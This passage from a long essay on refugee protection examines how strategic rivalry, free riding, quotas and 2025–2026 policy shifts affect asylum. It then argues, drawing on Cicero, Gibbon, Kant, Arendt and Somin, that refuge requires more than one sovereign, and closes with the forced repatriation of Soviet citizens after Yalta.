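American policy during the Cold War shows both effects. US law from 1957 defined a refugee as someone fleeing a communist country or the Middle East (Salehyan 2001, *Safe Haven*). Officials had reason to welcome Cubans after the 1959 revolution, since the exodus discredited communism and drained Cuba of educated people, and the exiles could organise against Fidel Castro, as some did in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Congress dropped the legal preference for people fleeing communism in 1980, when it adopted a definition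 based on the 1951 Convention, but officials went on favouring them. According to Jackson and Atkinson, in some years between 1988 and 2002 as many as 99 per cent of Cuban asylum seekers got refugee status. For Guatemalans and Salvadorans, whose governments the United States had armed, the figure was often below 10 per cent and sometimes below 1 per cent.

Salehyan concludes that strategic interests explain American policy much better than human rights norms do. The contrast between Cubans and Salvadorans supports this, since the written standard was the same for both. But the norms were still of some use, because the 1980 law gave rejected Salvadorans and Guatemalans grounds to sue. In 1991 the government settled a class action by agreeing to decide many of their claims again.

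Rivalry can make the public less willing to admit people from the rival country. *Geopolitical Rivalry and Anti-Immigrant Sentiment* describes an experiment in which more than 46,000 people in 22 democracies chose between imaginary applicants for permanent residence. Coming from a rival country lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by 7.6 percentage points. These applicants were ordinary immigrants, and respondents may have seen them as representatives of their governments rather than as victims. Refugees from a rival state therefore benefit from the rivalry only if people can tell that they are victims of that state. Russians who left after their country invaded Ukraine in 2022 had this problem, and several of Russia's neighbours soon closed their borders to most of them.

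### When the rivalry ends

If a government admits refugees to embarrass an enemy, it has less reason to do so once the two make peace. For example, from the mid-1990s the United States generally let Cubans stay if they reached American soil, and sent back those it caught at sea. President Barack Obama restored diplomatic relations with Cuba in 2015, and in January 2017 he ended the special treatment for those who reached land. The Cuban government had long wanted this change and agreed to take back deported Cubans. Cuba was still a one-party state that jailed its critics, so the danger to dissidents had changed much less than American policy.

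The end of the Cold War had a less clear effect. Jackson and Atkinson find no general fall in admissions after it, after controlling for other factors in their model. Salehyan thinks American policy became somewhat less discriminatory in the 1990s, but that admission still depended on strategy. Refugees now came mainly from places where the United States had intervened or had other interests, such as Iraq, Somalia and Bosnia.

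So the end of a rivalry probably changes which refugees a government favours more than how many it admits, though that may not help the people who lose their sponsor. Jackson and Atkinson suggest that UNHCR should concentrate on persuading a persecutor's ideological enemies to take its refugees. This seems sensible while the enmity lasts, but it doesn't help people fleeing a government with no ideological rivals, or one whose rivals are too poor or dangerous to live in.

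### Free riding

Refugee protection is partly what economists call a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. When a state takes in people who might otherwise destabilise a region, other states benefit without taking anyone in, so each would prefer that another state did it. Astri Suhrke, a Norwegian political scientist, applied this reasoning to refugee emergencies in a 1998 article on burden-sharing, and Salehyan built on it.

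Adding states may reduce a refugee's chances of admission, even if the states never agree to refuse together. The volunteer's dilemma, a simple model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows why. Suppose that every state wants someone to admit a refugee, that the burden on the state that does so is half of what each state gains, and that no state knows what the others will do. In the balanced outcome, where no state would gain by changing its behaviour, each volunteers only some of the time. The chance that at least one volunteers is 75 per cent with two states but only about 51 per cent with 32, because each additional state gives the others another reason to wait. The model treats all states alike, whereas in practice refugees usually arrive in a particular state, which cannot simply wait for another to act.

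Burden-sharing has worked best when powerful states had their own reasons to organise it. After the communist victory in Vietnam in 1975, hundreds of thousands of people fled to Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, which did not want to keep them. Salehyan reports that other countries, mainly the United States, Canada, Australia, France and Japan, resettled nearly 700,000 of them. Most Americans opposed the resettlement, but the US government wanted to help its former associates in Vietnam and its allies in the region.

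In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, Macedonia at first tried to keep out Albanians fleeing Kosovo. NATO needed Macedonia's cooperation, and offers of aid and resettlement persuaded Macedonia to let the refugees in. By early June, donor governments had pledged about $89 million to UNHCR for the crisis, more than half of it from the United States and Japan. But other states had resettled only about 72,000 people, while some 780,000 were in Albania, Macedonia and other places nearby. Norway, with fewer than five million people, took slightly more refugees than the United States.

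Salehyan contrasts this with Rwanda and Sierra Leone, where powerful countries had little at stake and did little. This kind of sharing depends on who the refugees' neighbours are, which refugees cannot control.

### What quotas have achieved

A quota gives each state a share of refugees, which removes the incentive to wait for others to admit them. The European Union tried this in 2015, when more than a million people arrived by sea, mostly in Greece and Italy. In two decisions, EU governments committed to moving 160,000 asylum seekers from those two countries to other member states within two years. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the larger decision, which covered 120,000 people, but it passed by majority vote.

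Member states moved about 35,000 people. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and the Czech Republic took twelve. The scheme also fell short because it covered only nationalities whose claims usually succeeded, and because far fewer people reached Greece after the EU made a deal with Türkiye in March 2016. In 2020, after the scheme had expired, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken their obligations. Still, 35,000 is many more people than any country promised to take at Évian, except the Dominican Republic, which did not keep its promise.

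The EU's current scheme, which has applied since June 2026, is more flexible. Every member state must contribute, but it can choose to take people, pay, or send staff and equipment. For 2026 ministers set a target of 21,000 places or €420 million, which is €20,000 per place. A government that will not admit anyone can still contribute, so refusal is less likely to make the scheme fail. But if most governments pay, the refugees stay where they are. Money helps Greece house people, but it does little for someone Greece has wrongly rejected.

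### The American proposals of 2025

On 25 September 2025 the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, led an event alongside the UN General Assembly about what had gone wrong with the asylum system. Speakers from Panama, Liberia, Bangladesh and Kosovo took part. Amnesty International's *The Trump administration's call to 'reframe' the global asylum system* lists the five principles that the administration put forward:

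1. Every state has a right to control its borders.
2. Nobody has a right to immigrate, or to receive asylum or refugee status in the country of their choice.
3. Refugee status is temporary.
4. Sovereign states, not transnational bodies, decide whether a country has become safe enough for refugees to return.
5. Every state must agree to take back its own nationals quickly.

Much of this is close to existing law. The 1951 Convention gives refugees no right to choose their country of asylum, and it lets refugee status end when the danger at home has gone. The main objection, which Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch both raised, is that the list does not mention non-refoulement.

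The State Department's invitation to an event claimed an "absolute right" to control borders. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Seeks to Rewrite Global Refugee Rules* replied that non-refoulement limits this right, because a state that may not send someone back to torture must give them some way to get protection. It also argued that refugees cannot be expected to go home if the threat they fled is unchanged or worse. It accepted that states decide when return is possible, but said they should respect UNHCR's assessments because governments often have conflicting interests.

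Amnesty's other main concern was that asylum seekers would have to claim protection in the first country they entered. About two-thirds of refugees already live next to their home country, so the rule would change little for most of them. It would matter most to people whose neighbouring countries are dangerous. Amnesty reported that Iran had forced more than a million people back to Afghanistan in 2025, and that Pakistan had returned a similar number since October 2023. An Afghan who has to ask for asylum in one of those countries has only one chance, in a country determined by geography. In the invented example, this is like moving from the row for 32 states to the row for one.

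The administration could point to a real problem. Some people claim asylum because they have no other legal way to migrate, and their claims delay everyone else's. But a fair and fast procedure could address this problem without leaving non-refoulement off the list.

The US did not announce that it would leave the 1967 Protocol, but the State Department was reviewing all American treaty commitments under an order President Donald Trump had signed that February.

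### The case for a second protocol

The Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thinks that governments should amend the system before more of them abandon it. Its proposal, in Migration Policy Institute's *Mending, Not Ending, the Refugee Convention Could Save the Protection System*, is a new protocol that would leave the 1951 text alone, as the 1967 Protocol did. It would have three main parts:

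- rules on when refugees may move on from the first safe country, and minimum standards for agreements to send them back there
- a plan for mass displacement, possibly with a temporary status and emergency resettlement
- more money for the countries that host most refugees, on condition that refugees there get legal status and the right to work

Under the proposal, rich countries would pay more and open legal routes such as humanitarian visas in return for fewer unplanned arrivals. The institute accepts that governments could do most of this under existing law, but argues that they lack the incentive and that clear rules would be better than governments ignoring the courts.

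The 1967 Protocol took only 21 months from start to adoption, but it is an awkward precedent. By then UNHCR was already helping refugees from outside Europe and from later crises, so the Protocol mostly brought the law into line with practice. A new protocol would require governments to settle their disagreement over which states should take which refugees. The 1977 conference on territorial asylum, which ended without a treaty, may be a better guide.

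The institute acknowledges that the loudest calls for reform have also come from rich destination countries. Those countries can get much of what they want without a treaty, by paying individual governments to take people or hold them back. Host countries such as Chad and Uganda would gain most from binding promises of money, but they have less to bargain with. Their strongest threat is to stop hosting refugees, which would harm the refugees first.

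### What has happened since

The Refugee Convention turned 75 in July 2026. For the anniversary, UNHCR ran a campaign called The Promise, which asked governments to renew their commitment to refugees (Global Issues, *75 years later, the promise to protect refugees faces its greatest test*, 2026). *6 refugees speak out as UN-backed treaty to help people fleeing war* (Keaten and Brito, 2026) describes a treaty under strain, with some countries denying entry to asylum seekers and the United States leading a policy of sending them to third countries.

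In 2026, courts and legislatures gave governments much of the freedom Landau had asked for. Early in the year the EU dropped its requirement that a refugee have some connection with the safe third country. In June the US Supreme Court allowed officials to stop people just short of the border, and in November the Strasbourg court made its exception for Belarus. None of these changes required amending the Convention. Separate institutions made these decisions for separate reasons, but each decision made it easier to refuse people. In this way, many states can end up refusing refugees at the same time without agreeing to.

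The new High Commissioner for Refugees, Barham Salih, a former president of Iraq who was once a refugee, addressed the UN Security Council on 25 September 2026. *UN refugee chief urges action from Security Council* (Lederer, 2026) reports that he asked its members to end the wars that force people to flee. He also defended his goal of halving, by 2035, the number of long-term refugees who depend on aid. Funding for this goal is uncertain. *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that cuts were sharply reducing the number of people UN agencies could help.

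At the same meeting the American representative, Jennifer Locetta, supported Salih's goal of having more refugees go home but repeated the demands of the year before. According to Alwihda Info's *L'ONU et les États-Unis appellent à réformer le système d'asile* (2026), she said that countries of origin must create the conditions for return and readmit their nationals, and called for urgent reforms to stop economic migrants from abusing asylum. If return is to be a proper end to refuge and not a way to avoid providing it, someone has to judge whether home is safe, and Washington wants each government to judge for itself.

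### A common authority

An authority above states could solve the free-rider problem by deciding where each refugee goes. Within Germany, asylum seekers are distributed among the sixteen federal states by a formula based on tax revenue and population, and no federal state can opt out. The EU's experience in 2015 suggests that a weaker authority struggles to do this, because it can rule against a government that refuses refugees but cannot easily make it admit them.

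Whether refugees would be better off depends on how willing the authority was to accept them and on what it replaced. Suppose it could find a place for everyone it accepted. In the invented example, it would have to accept more than 81 per cent of people to do better than 32 states deciding independently. If those states tended to refuse together, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. On these numbers, even a fairly strict authority could have improved on Évian.

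If 1,000 people each applied to 32 independent states, about 800 would find a place, and a total refusal would be very unlikely. But an authority with a single policy might admit refugees 81 per cent of the time and still shut out all 1,000 when its policy changed. An authority strong enough to make a reluctant state admit refugees could probably also stop a willing one. In 1939 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands were free to take the *St. Louis* passengers after Cuba and the United States had refused them. The passengers would have had no other state to turn to under a common authority that had decided against them.

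## The argument that refuge needs more than one sovereign

If a common authority over admissions also held all the other powers of government, it could persecute people itself, and they would have no other government to turn to. Writers since Cicero have noticed this problem, usually in a sentence or two. The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Refuge from a ruler is protection by a power that the ruler cannot command.
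2. A power that can give such protection, on territory the fugitive can reach, is another sovereign or belongs to one.
3. Under a single world sovereign there is no other sovereign.
4. So nobody could find refuge from a single world sovereign.

The first premise's definition of refuge leaves out people who escape a ruler by hiding, by going far away, or because the ruler loses interest in them, so it may seem too narrow. The Adam Smith Institute's *No escape from World Government*, a short polemic against a campaign for global democracy, cites the religious dissenters who left England for America in 1620. But they settled on land that the English king claimed, and nobody in the new colony had the authority to refuse him anything, so they were relying on distance and his indifference. Some of them had earlier lived in Leiden, where they had refuge in the stricter sense because the Dutch Republic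 could have refused to hand them over.

The second premise includes "or belongs to one" because the protector need not be sovereign itself. Officials in Bavaria can shelter someone from the French government because they answer to Germany. Courts are a harder case, because ministers cannot command independent judges, and a judge may order the government to leave someone alone. This protection is real, but the judges and ministers belong to the same sovereign, and if every part of that sovereign acted against someone, they would need a protector outside it. If the argument is right, people under a world sovereign might still be protected, but any protection would have to come from the authority they were afraid of.

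Understood this way, the conclusion is close to true by definition. It is therefore hard to deny, but it does not establish how often people would need refuge from a world sovereign, or how many of the people who need refuge now can get it. The argument also shows only that plural sovereignty, the division of the world among several sovereigns, is necessary for refuge. Évian refutes the separate claim that plural sovereignty is sufficient, so that people who flee will find refuge as long as other sovereigns exist.

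### Four conditions of refuge

Refuge requires that a fugitive can escape the persecutor and that another state lets them in. That state must be able to refuse to return them if the persecutor demands it, and the persecutor's agents must be unable to reach them there.

| Condition | A case where it failed |
|---|---|
| A way out | Germany banned Jewish emigration in October 1941 |
| A state willing to admit | Most of the governments at Évian declined to take more refugees |
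| That state's independence of the persecutor | Vichy France handed over Julius Hermanns, whom France had admitted in 1939 |
| Safety from the persecutor's agents there | A Soviet agent killed Leon Trotsky in Mexico in 1940 |

The argument depends only on the independence of the place of refuge. A world sovereign might leave the roads open, some of its provinces might be willing to take people in, and its police might be incompetent, but no province could lawfully defy it.

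The conditions also explain why plural sovereignty isn't sufficient for refuge. It guarantees that other states are legally independent of the persecutor, as Vichy France formally was, but whether a state will actually refuse a persecutor depends on its strength and interests. The other three conditions depend on geography, politics and policing.

### Rome's exiles

*Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 4* contains an early statement of the problem. In April 49 BC, early in the civil war between Julius Caesar and Pompey, Cicero wrote to the jurist Servius Sulpicius Rufus that military commanders had divided the whole world among themselves. He thought he ought to leave Italy, and was wondering how to do it and which country to choose. He had that choice because the war had divided control of territory.

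By September 46 BC Caesar had beaten most of his opponents. Marcus Claudius Marcellus, a former consul who had sided with Pompey, was living in Mytilene, on Lesbos. Cicero urged him to come home. In one letter he asked Marcellus, "what place is free from the master's hand?" In another he wrote that Marcellus would be in the power of the man he was fleeing wherever he went, because that power had "embraced the whole world".

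This was an exaggeration, since Caesar did not control the Parthian Empire to the east and Pompey's sons were still fighting in Spain. Cicero was also trying to persuade Marcellus to submit, not objecting to universal rule. He argued that if no place was out of Caesar's reach, an exile might as well live in his own house and keep his property. Cicero admitted that Marcellus might not be able to say what he thought in Rome, but told him "you may certainly hold your tongue". So having nowhere to escape to also affects people who never try to leave, because it gives them a reason to submit to the ruler.

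Caesar had left Marcellus alone in Mytilene, but whether that counts as refuge depends on what freedom requires. Peruniak's *A Republican Theory of Political Asylum* takes from republican philosophy the view that a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Marcellus was safe only as long as Caesar chose to tolerate him, since nobody in Mytilene could have protected him if Caesar had changed his mind.

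Caesar agreed to pardon Marcellus after the whole Senate rose to plead for it. Marcellus set out for home the next spring, but at Piraeus, the port of Athens, his friend Publius Magius Cilo stabbed him to death and then killed himself. The letters' translator, Evelyn Shuckburgh, suspected that Cilo was jealous because Caesar had not recalled him too. Sulpicius, who arranged the funeral, could not persuade the Athenians to allow a grave inside the city. They gave religious reasons, but Shuckburgh thought they might also have been afraid to honour a prominent member of the losing side. Athens was legally a free city that ran its own internal affairs, but if Shuckburgh was right, the Athenians still worried about what Caesar would think of a burial there.

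Edward Gibbon quoted Cicero's warning to Marcellus in the third chapter of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), part of which is online as CCEL's *The Constitution In The Age Of The Antonines*. He quoted it while arguing that the Romans had suffered more under their bad emperors than the victims of any other tyranny, because they remembered being free and because they could not escape.

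Gibbon compared Rome with the Europe of his own day, which was divided into independent states. A European tyrant would feel some restraint from the example of other rulers, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. Someone who displeased him could cross a border and easily find "a secure refuge, a new fortune adequate to his merit". But the Roman Empire "filled the world", and when one man ruled it, the world became a "safe and dreary prison" for his enemies. Someone exiled to a rocky island or the frozen banks of the Danube could not hope to cross the empire's vast territory without being caught. Beyond it were only the ocean, deserts, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would gladly hand over a fugitive to win the emperor's protection.

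In a footnote, Gibbon mentions a Roman knight who tried to flee to the Parthians under the emperor Tiberius. The authorities stopped him at the straits of Sicily, and Tiberius thought the example so harmless that he did not bother to punish him. The story complicates Gibbon's contrast, because the knight was heading for another sovereign, one strong enough to defy Rome. The empire was a prison because its neighbours were hard to reach, hostile or obedient. Gibbon's Rome is therefore an imperfect example of a single world sovereign, but it shows well how refuge can fail even when there are several.

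The other half of Gibbon's comparison is too optimistic. His fugitive has talents that will earn a new fortune abroad, and moves among countries that resemble one another in "religion, language, and manners". Refuge was not so easy to obtain for the passengers on the *St. Louis*. But the comment about resemblance is useful, because a fugitive needs a state that is politically separate from the persecutor and in which they can make a living.

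Gibbon thought that people had never been happier than between AD 96 and 180, when a series of good emperors held absolute power over the Roman Empire. But he worried that this happiness depended on one man's character and that a worse successor would inherit the same power, as the much worse Commodus did in 180.

### Kant on strangers and universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795) argues for a duty of hospitality and against universal monarchy. According to Kant, a stranger who arrives peacefully in another country has a right to visit without being treated as an enemy, but no right to settle. The inhabitants may turn the stranger away only if doing so will not cause the stranger's destruction.

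Kant also preferred a world of separate states to one in which a single power had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapsed into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* treats this as the most forceful statement of the objection that world government would become a tyranny, and quotes his claim that such a despotism would end in "the graveyard of freedom".

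Kant objected to universal monarchy because of how a universal monarch would govern. He did not say he opposed it because it would leave strangers without a host. He thought a world republic was correct in theory, but he settled for a league of free states because states would not agree to give up their sovereignty.

Scholars also disagree about whether Kant's idea of hospitality amounts to asylum. Christopher Meckstroth, a political theorist, thinks Kant meant only to deny European colonisers an excuse for war. Earlier writers had argued that a people who refused to trade with visitors wronged them, and that the visitors could avenge this by force. On Meckstroth's reading, Kant replied that the hosts were entitled to refuse, and gave strangers no claim that a court could enforce.

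Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's Political Philosophy*, finds a "modest right of asylum" in Kant. In one draft, Kant writes that people must not drive a ship sheltering from a storm back into danger, and that the crew may stay until they have a suitable opportunity to leave. Ulas admits that the draft is about storms rather than persecution, but sees no reason to limit the principle to sailors. This seems right, because Kant's test is whether turning someone away would destroy them, and persecution can destroy a person as a storm can. The resulting duty is close to modern non-refoulement.

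### The modern case against a world state

Hannah Arendt, the German-Jewish political theorist, fled Germany in 1933 and was stateless for years. In a 1968 essay that E-International Relations quotes, she called the idea of a single state with authority over everyone "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She also argued that nobody could be a citizen of the world in the way people are citizens of their countries, because a citizen belongs to "a country among countries".

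But Arendt did not think existing states protected people well. In a passage from her best-known book, which For Work / Against Work reproduces, she wrote that only once humanity was completely organised could losing one's home and political status mean "expulsion from humanity altogether". Once states had divided up the whole earth, people rejected by all of them had no unclaimed land to go to. She was describing a world of many states, but her point applies with more force to a world state, because one rejection would be enough to leave a person with nowhere to go, whereas today every state has to reject them.

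Ilya Somin, an American law professor, makes the fullest recent version of the case in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Most opponents of world government want to protect national sovereignty, but Somin calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world and supports a strong presumption in favour of open borders. He values separate states because people can move between them, which he calls voting with their feet. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, but a person who moves to another country gets a different government. He argues that under a world government there would be "nowhere else to go".

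Somin has in mind a much larger group than refugees, including people who leave because of high taxes or a bad economy. The case is weaker for them than for someone fleeing the police, because a world state could contain regions with different taxes and let people move among them. Somin admits that a world government might even increase this kind of movement by removing the barriers that states now put up, but he replies that it might not, since many governments restrict movement inside their own borders.

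Somin's main worry is a global dictatorship that lasts. Rival states did much to bring down past totalitarian governments, Nazi Germany by force and the Soviet bloc partly by example. A world dictatorship would have no rivals. Somin guesses that even if there were a world government, the probability of global totalitarianism in the next century or two would be "far less than 50 percent", but he thinks this is still too high given how bad the outcome would be.

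He illustrates the danger with a democratic world government that has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance that it becomes one is about 63 per cent. He gives 37 per cent, which is about the chance that it remains a democracy throughout (0.99^100). The correct figure makes his point stronger.

Now suppose instead that the world has ten states of equal size and that no dictatorship ever recovers. Each state has the same yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship, independently of the others. After a century, 63 per cent of people on average will still live under a dictatorship, so having more states has not improved the average person's government. But the chance that all ten states have become dictatorships is about 0.634^10, or 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, at least one democracy survives and might take people in.

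Real states do not fail independently, as Europe showed in the 1930s. A dictatorship may conquer its neighbours, and a surviving democracy may keep its borders closed. Dictatorships also sometimes return to democracy. The gap between 63 and 1 per cent would therefore be smaller in practice, though some of it would probably remain as long as states did not all fail together.

### Whether states create the refugees they shelter

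In *The Refugee in International Society* (2008), Emma Haddad argued that the system of separate states inevitably produces refugees, and that there would be none without borders to cross. The system assumes that every person belongs to a state that protects them, and refugees are the people who do not.

The argument is partly about the definition of a refugee. A world state would have no refugees in the legal sense, because nobody could be outside the country of their nationality. But the people it persecuted would be in the same danger as before, and would resemble today's internally displaced people.

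Haddad also makes a claim about causes, and the evidence for it is stronger. Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), describes how European governments between the wars came to treat the state as the property of one nation. After the First World War, the League of Nations supervised treaties to protect minorities in eastern Europe. In her view, the treaties made it explicit that only people of the same national origin as the majority could count on the full protection of the law. Governments also began to get rid of people they did not want by cancelling their citizenship. France passed a law in 1915 against naturalised citizens of enemy origin, and Belgium, Italy, Austria and Germany later passed their own. At least 350,000 of the Russians whom the Soviet government had disowned were still stateless some 25 years later.

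A world state could not deport people to another country or treat them as agents of a foreign power, so some of this would disappear, as would the displacement that wars between states cause. But governments also persecute people for reasons that do not involve other states, as when Tiberius had senators killed without any rival nation to expel them to.

The objection doesn't weaken the claim that refuge needs more than one sovereign, because a system of separate states can produce refugees and still be the only system that can shelter them. It does affect whether such a system is worth having. Suppose separate states persecute 100 people, of whom 40 find refuge abroad and 60 remain in danger. If a world state would persecute only 50, fewer people would be in danger, even if none of them could escape. Somin could answer that this comparison leaves out the worst case, in which the world state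 persecutes millions. Nobody knows how likely that is, and people who otherwise agree could still disagree about whether to take the risk.

Arendt gives a detail that supports the value of having another sovereign. The Nazis made sure that Jews with foreign nationality lost it no later than the day they were deported. A foreign government could ask what had happened to its citizens, but no government had clear standing to ask about people who were stateless. The officials who arranged the deportations apparently thought preventing such inquiries was worth the extra paperwork.

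A related objection is that asylum is only a repair to the state system, so a world without that system would not need it. Joseph Carens, a political theorist in Toronto, provided part of the reasoning in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013). He argued that because the state system assigns people to states, states together have a duty to help those for whom the assignment is disastrous. David Owen, a British political philosopher, similarly argued in *What Do We Owe to Refugees?* (2020) that an international order that leaves people at the mercy of their own states can be legitimate only if it has a way to protect those whose states fail them.

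Neither Carens nor Owen concludes that a world state would make asylum unnecessary, and their reasoning does not support that conclusion. They find fault with a person's dependence on one government for protection, since that government may turn on them or collapse. A world state would have the same fault, and if it turned on people or collapsed, no other government could take over. Their account explains well why states owe something to refugees, and it fits the argument for plural sovereignty better than it fits the objection.

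### A world state bound by law

Defenders of world government have long thought that it could be made safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dante gave two reasons in the early fourteenth century for wanting a universal emperor. The first was that a ruler who already possessed everything would have nothing left to desire, and so no motive for conquest. The second was that when two equal rulers disagree, someone with wider authority must judge between them.

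Gibbon's account of the emperors answers Dante's first reason well. The emperors had no equals to envy, but many of them still killed people, often because they feared their victims. Dante's second reason is better, and Ulas makes a version of it on behalf of refugees.

Suppose a state decides it can safely send an asylum seeker home, but the applicant believes they will die there. Both are interpreting the same duty, but the state's interpretation prevails because the state controls the border. For Kant, people are not free if they are subject to someone else's private judgment, so individuals need common laws, a court and a way to enforce its decisions. Ulas argues that states and asylum seekers need them too.

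A league of states would not be enough, because it would represent governments and not the applicant, who may have no state. A world parliament and court would also be inadequate if states could leave at will. A state that lost an asylum case could withdraw and expel the person anyway, while the applicant would have no matching right to ignore a decision against them. Ulas concludes that Kant's own principles point towards a federal world government, perhaps one limited to disputes of this kind.

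Some Kantians resist this by comparing a state's territory to a person's body. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein treats unauthorised entry as a wrong similar to battery. Ulas replies that, on this view, a duty to admit someone who would otherwise die would be a duty to tolerate battery, which Kant could not have accepted. Borders also move, and a state that loses a province is still a state. Ulas therefore thinks that when an asylum seeker arrives, it makes more sense to see the territory as land that the citizens claim and the newcomer may have a competing claim to.

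The philosopher Thomas Mertens objected in 1996 that hospitality makes no sense under a world government, because everyone would be a member and so nobody would be a stranger. Ulas answers that the federation's member states could keep their own citizenships and borders, and that world citizenship need not include a right to live anywhere. This reply is convincing, because a Peruvian in Colombia could still be a foreigner who needed permission to stay, even if both countries were subject to the same federal court.

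The argument is also persuasive as a criticism of the present system. When Poland defied the Strasbourg court over the man it sent back to Belarus, the court could do little except award damages. A federal authority that could make Poland obey would have done more for him. Having many sovereign states does not guarantee refuge, because all of them may want to refuse the same person. Ulas offers a remedy, since the federation could force one of them to admit that person.

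But this would be refuge from a member state, not from the federation. If the federal government were the persecutor, the applicant would have to bring the case to a federal court. The same problem arises with Dante's emperor, who was to be "a first and supreme judge" of everyone else's disputes, because nobody could judge a dispute with him.

A federation that only heard asylum cases might be harmless, but the Cato Institute essay doubts that such limits would last. Somin points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. This shows that federal governments tend to grow, but it is much weaker evidence that they become tyrannies, because people still flee to all three countries.

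A constitution could also give member states the right to refuse when the federal government demanded a fugitive. If nobody could lawfully overrule that refusal, each member state would be sovereign over the question, and the world would still have more than one sovereign in the respect that matters for refuge. If a federal body could overrule it, a fugitive from the federation would have no refuge. The necessity claim holds either way, but a defender of federal world government could readily accept the first design. It resembles the new law Arendt called for in a preface to her book, which would cover all of humanity but have "strictly limited" power rooted in territorial entities.

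The remaining disagreement is about whether a member state could in practice refuse to surrender a fugitive. Albert Einstein proposed in 1946 that a world government should have a clear constitution and control all offensive weapons in order to prevent war between states. This would probably have prevented such wars, but a member state that wanted to protect a fugitive would have no means of defending its legal right to do so. Somin adds that nuclear-armed states now deter one another, whereas a tyrannical world government with all the weapons could use them against a rebellious region without fear of retaliation.

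### Many sovereigns and no refuge

The objection that plural sovereignty often fails refugees is correct, and Évian is the best-known example. Arendt thought that the right of asylum broke down between the wars because hundreds of thousands of stateless people arrived at once. Asylum had worked for individual exiles, and it had spared the state of refuge from having to treat innocent people as outlaws. But it had always been an exception in a system where states used treaties to keep control over their citizens abroad, and governments came to see it as an anachronism that interfered with their rights.

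States' refusals to admit refugees count against the claim that having more than one sovereign is enough to secure refuge, but not against the claim that it is necessary. The necessity claim has practical importance only because states do not always refuse. Most of the Jews who left Germany and Austria before the war were safe because some foreign government, often reluctantly, had let them in.

Peruniak argues that refugees have no control over the process that admits them and little protection against return, so the best they can hope for is "to trade one 'tyrant' or 'master' for another". A government that can withdraw its permission to stay has power over a refugee, as the Afghans who had to leave Iran and Pakistan in 2025 found out. Still, "tyrant" seems too strong a word for most states of refuge, and someone fleeing execution would gladly make the trade. Peruniak proposes moving decisions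 about asylum to local bodies and giving refugees seats on them, so that they have some control over their hosts as well as distance from their persecutors.

Peruniak's proposal would not help a refugee whose hosts take orders from the persecutor or have agreed to help it. Gibbon's dependent kings ruled their own territories, so a Roman who fled to one of them would have crossed a real border, but the king would still have sent him back.

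## When separate states return or hunt each other's exiles

Governments much more independent than the kings Gibbon described have also returned fugitives, or let a persecutor's agents come and take them, because they had agreed to do so.

### The return of Soviet citizens after Yalta

At the end of the Second World War, millions of Soviet citizens were in Germany or in areas it had occupied. The University of Nottingham's *Repatriation*, a briefing paper by historians, reports about 2.4 million captured soldiers and 4.3 million civilians, most of whom the Germans had taken as forced labourers. A small minority had served in the German army, some as volunteers and others as conscripts.

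On 11 February 1945, at the Yalta conference, the United States and Britain each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union about these people. Under the American version, the *Agreement Relating to Prisoners of War and Civilians* (1945), each side would hold the other's liberated citizens in camps and hand them over. It contained no exception for people who did not want to go, but it did not mention force either. American military planners noted, in a paper the U.S. State Department later published, that the agreement also did not define a Soviet citizen.

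Both Western governments decided to use force. They wanted their own soldiers back from German camps that the Red Army was overrunning, and feared that Stalin would delay their return if they kept his citizens. The British war secretary, P. J. Grigg, had already written that if the choice was between "hardship to our men and death to Russians our choice is plain".

*The Forced Repatriation of Soviet Citizens* (Dismukes 1996), a master's thesis by a US naval officer, reports that the Allied command delivered 2,034,000 people to the Soviet Union between May and September 1945. Nobody knows how many went unwillingly. The Nottingham historians think most of the former prisoners and labourers wanted to rejoin their families, but UNHCR's *The early years* reports that many others did not want to return, particularly Ukrainians and people from the Baltic states. The Soviet police interrogated returnees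 in special camps and charged about 350,000 with collaboration or spying, which usually led to prison and forced labour.

As news of this spread, people fought harder to stay. At Kempten, in southern Germany, American officers had a list of about 410 prisoners to return, all of whom had served on the German side. About half escaped on the night of 11 August while their American guards looked away. The next morning, military police used fists and rifle butts to drag others out of the camp church. About 90 reached the railway station, but only about 50 were still on the train when it left the following day.

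American soldiers began to avoid the work. In one group of 25 assigned to it, 21 reported sick. Dismukes estimates that 500,000 Soviet citizens escaped return and gives soldiers much of the credit, though the records that might confirm this were still classified.

General Dwight Eisenhower banned the use of force in returns on 4 September and asked Washington to review the policy. British newspapers were criticising the returns by then, and most of the American and British prisoners were home, so Stalin had less to bargain with. In December Washington limited forced return to people captured in German uniform, members of the Soviet forces who had never been discharged, and people whom the Soviet Union accused, with reasonable proof, of helping the enemy. Within these groups, it applied only to those who had been Soviet citizens living in the Soviet Union on 1 September 1939. This spared people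 from the Baltic states and eastern Poland, which the Soviet Union had annexed after that date.

Britain still wanted to send everyone back. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Durbrow (1945), who ran the State Department's Eastern European division, describes a British diplomat asking the Americans to agree to returning everyone, by force if necessary. Durbrow replied that the Yalta agreement required the United States only to "facilitate" repatriation. The two governments had made much the same promise to Stalin, so their disagreement shows that using force was a choice.

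The narrower policy was still brutal. Hummel's *Operation Keelhaul* describes how American troops near Plattling, in Bavaria, woke prisoners at five in the morning on 24 February 1946 with searchlights mounted on tanks. The troops beat those who resisted and put 1,590 men on a train to be handed over to the Soviet authorities. The last forced returns were in 1947.

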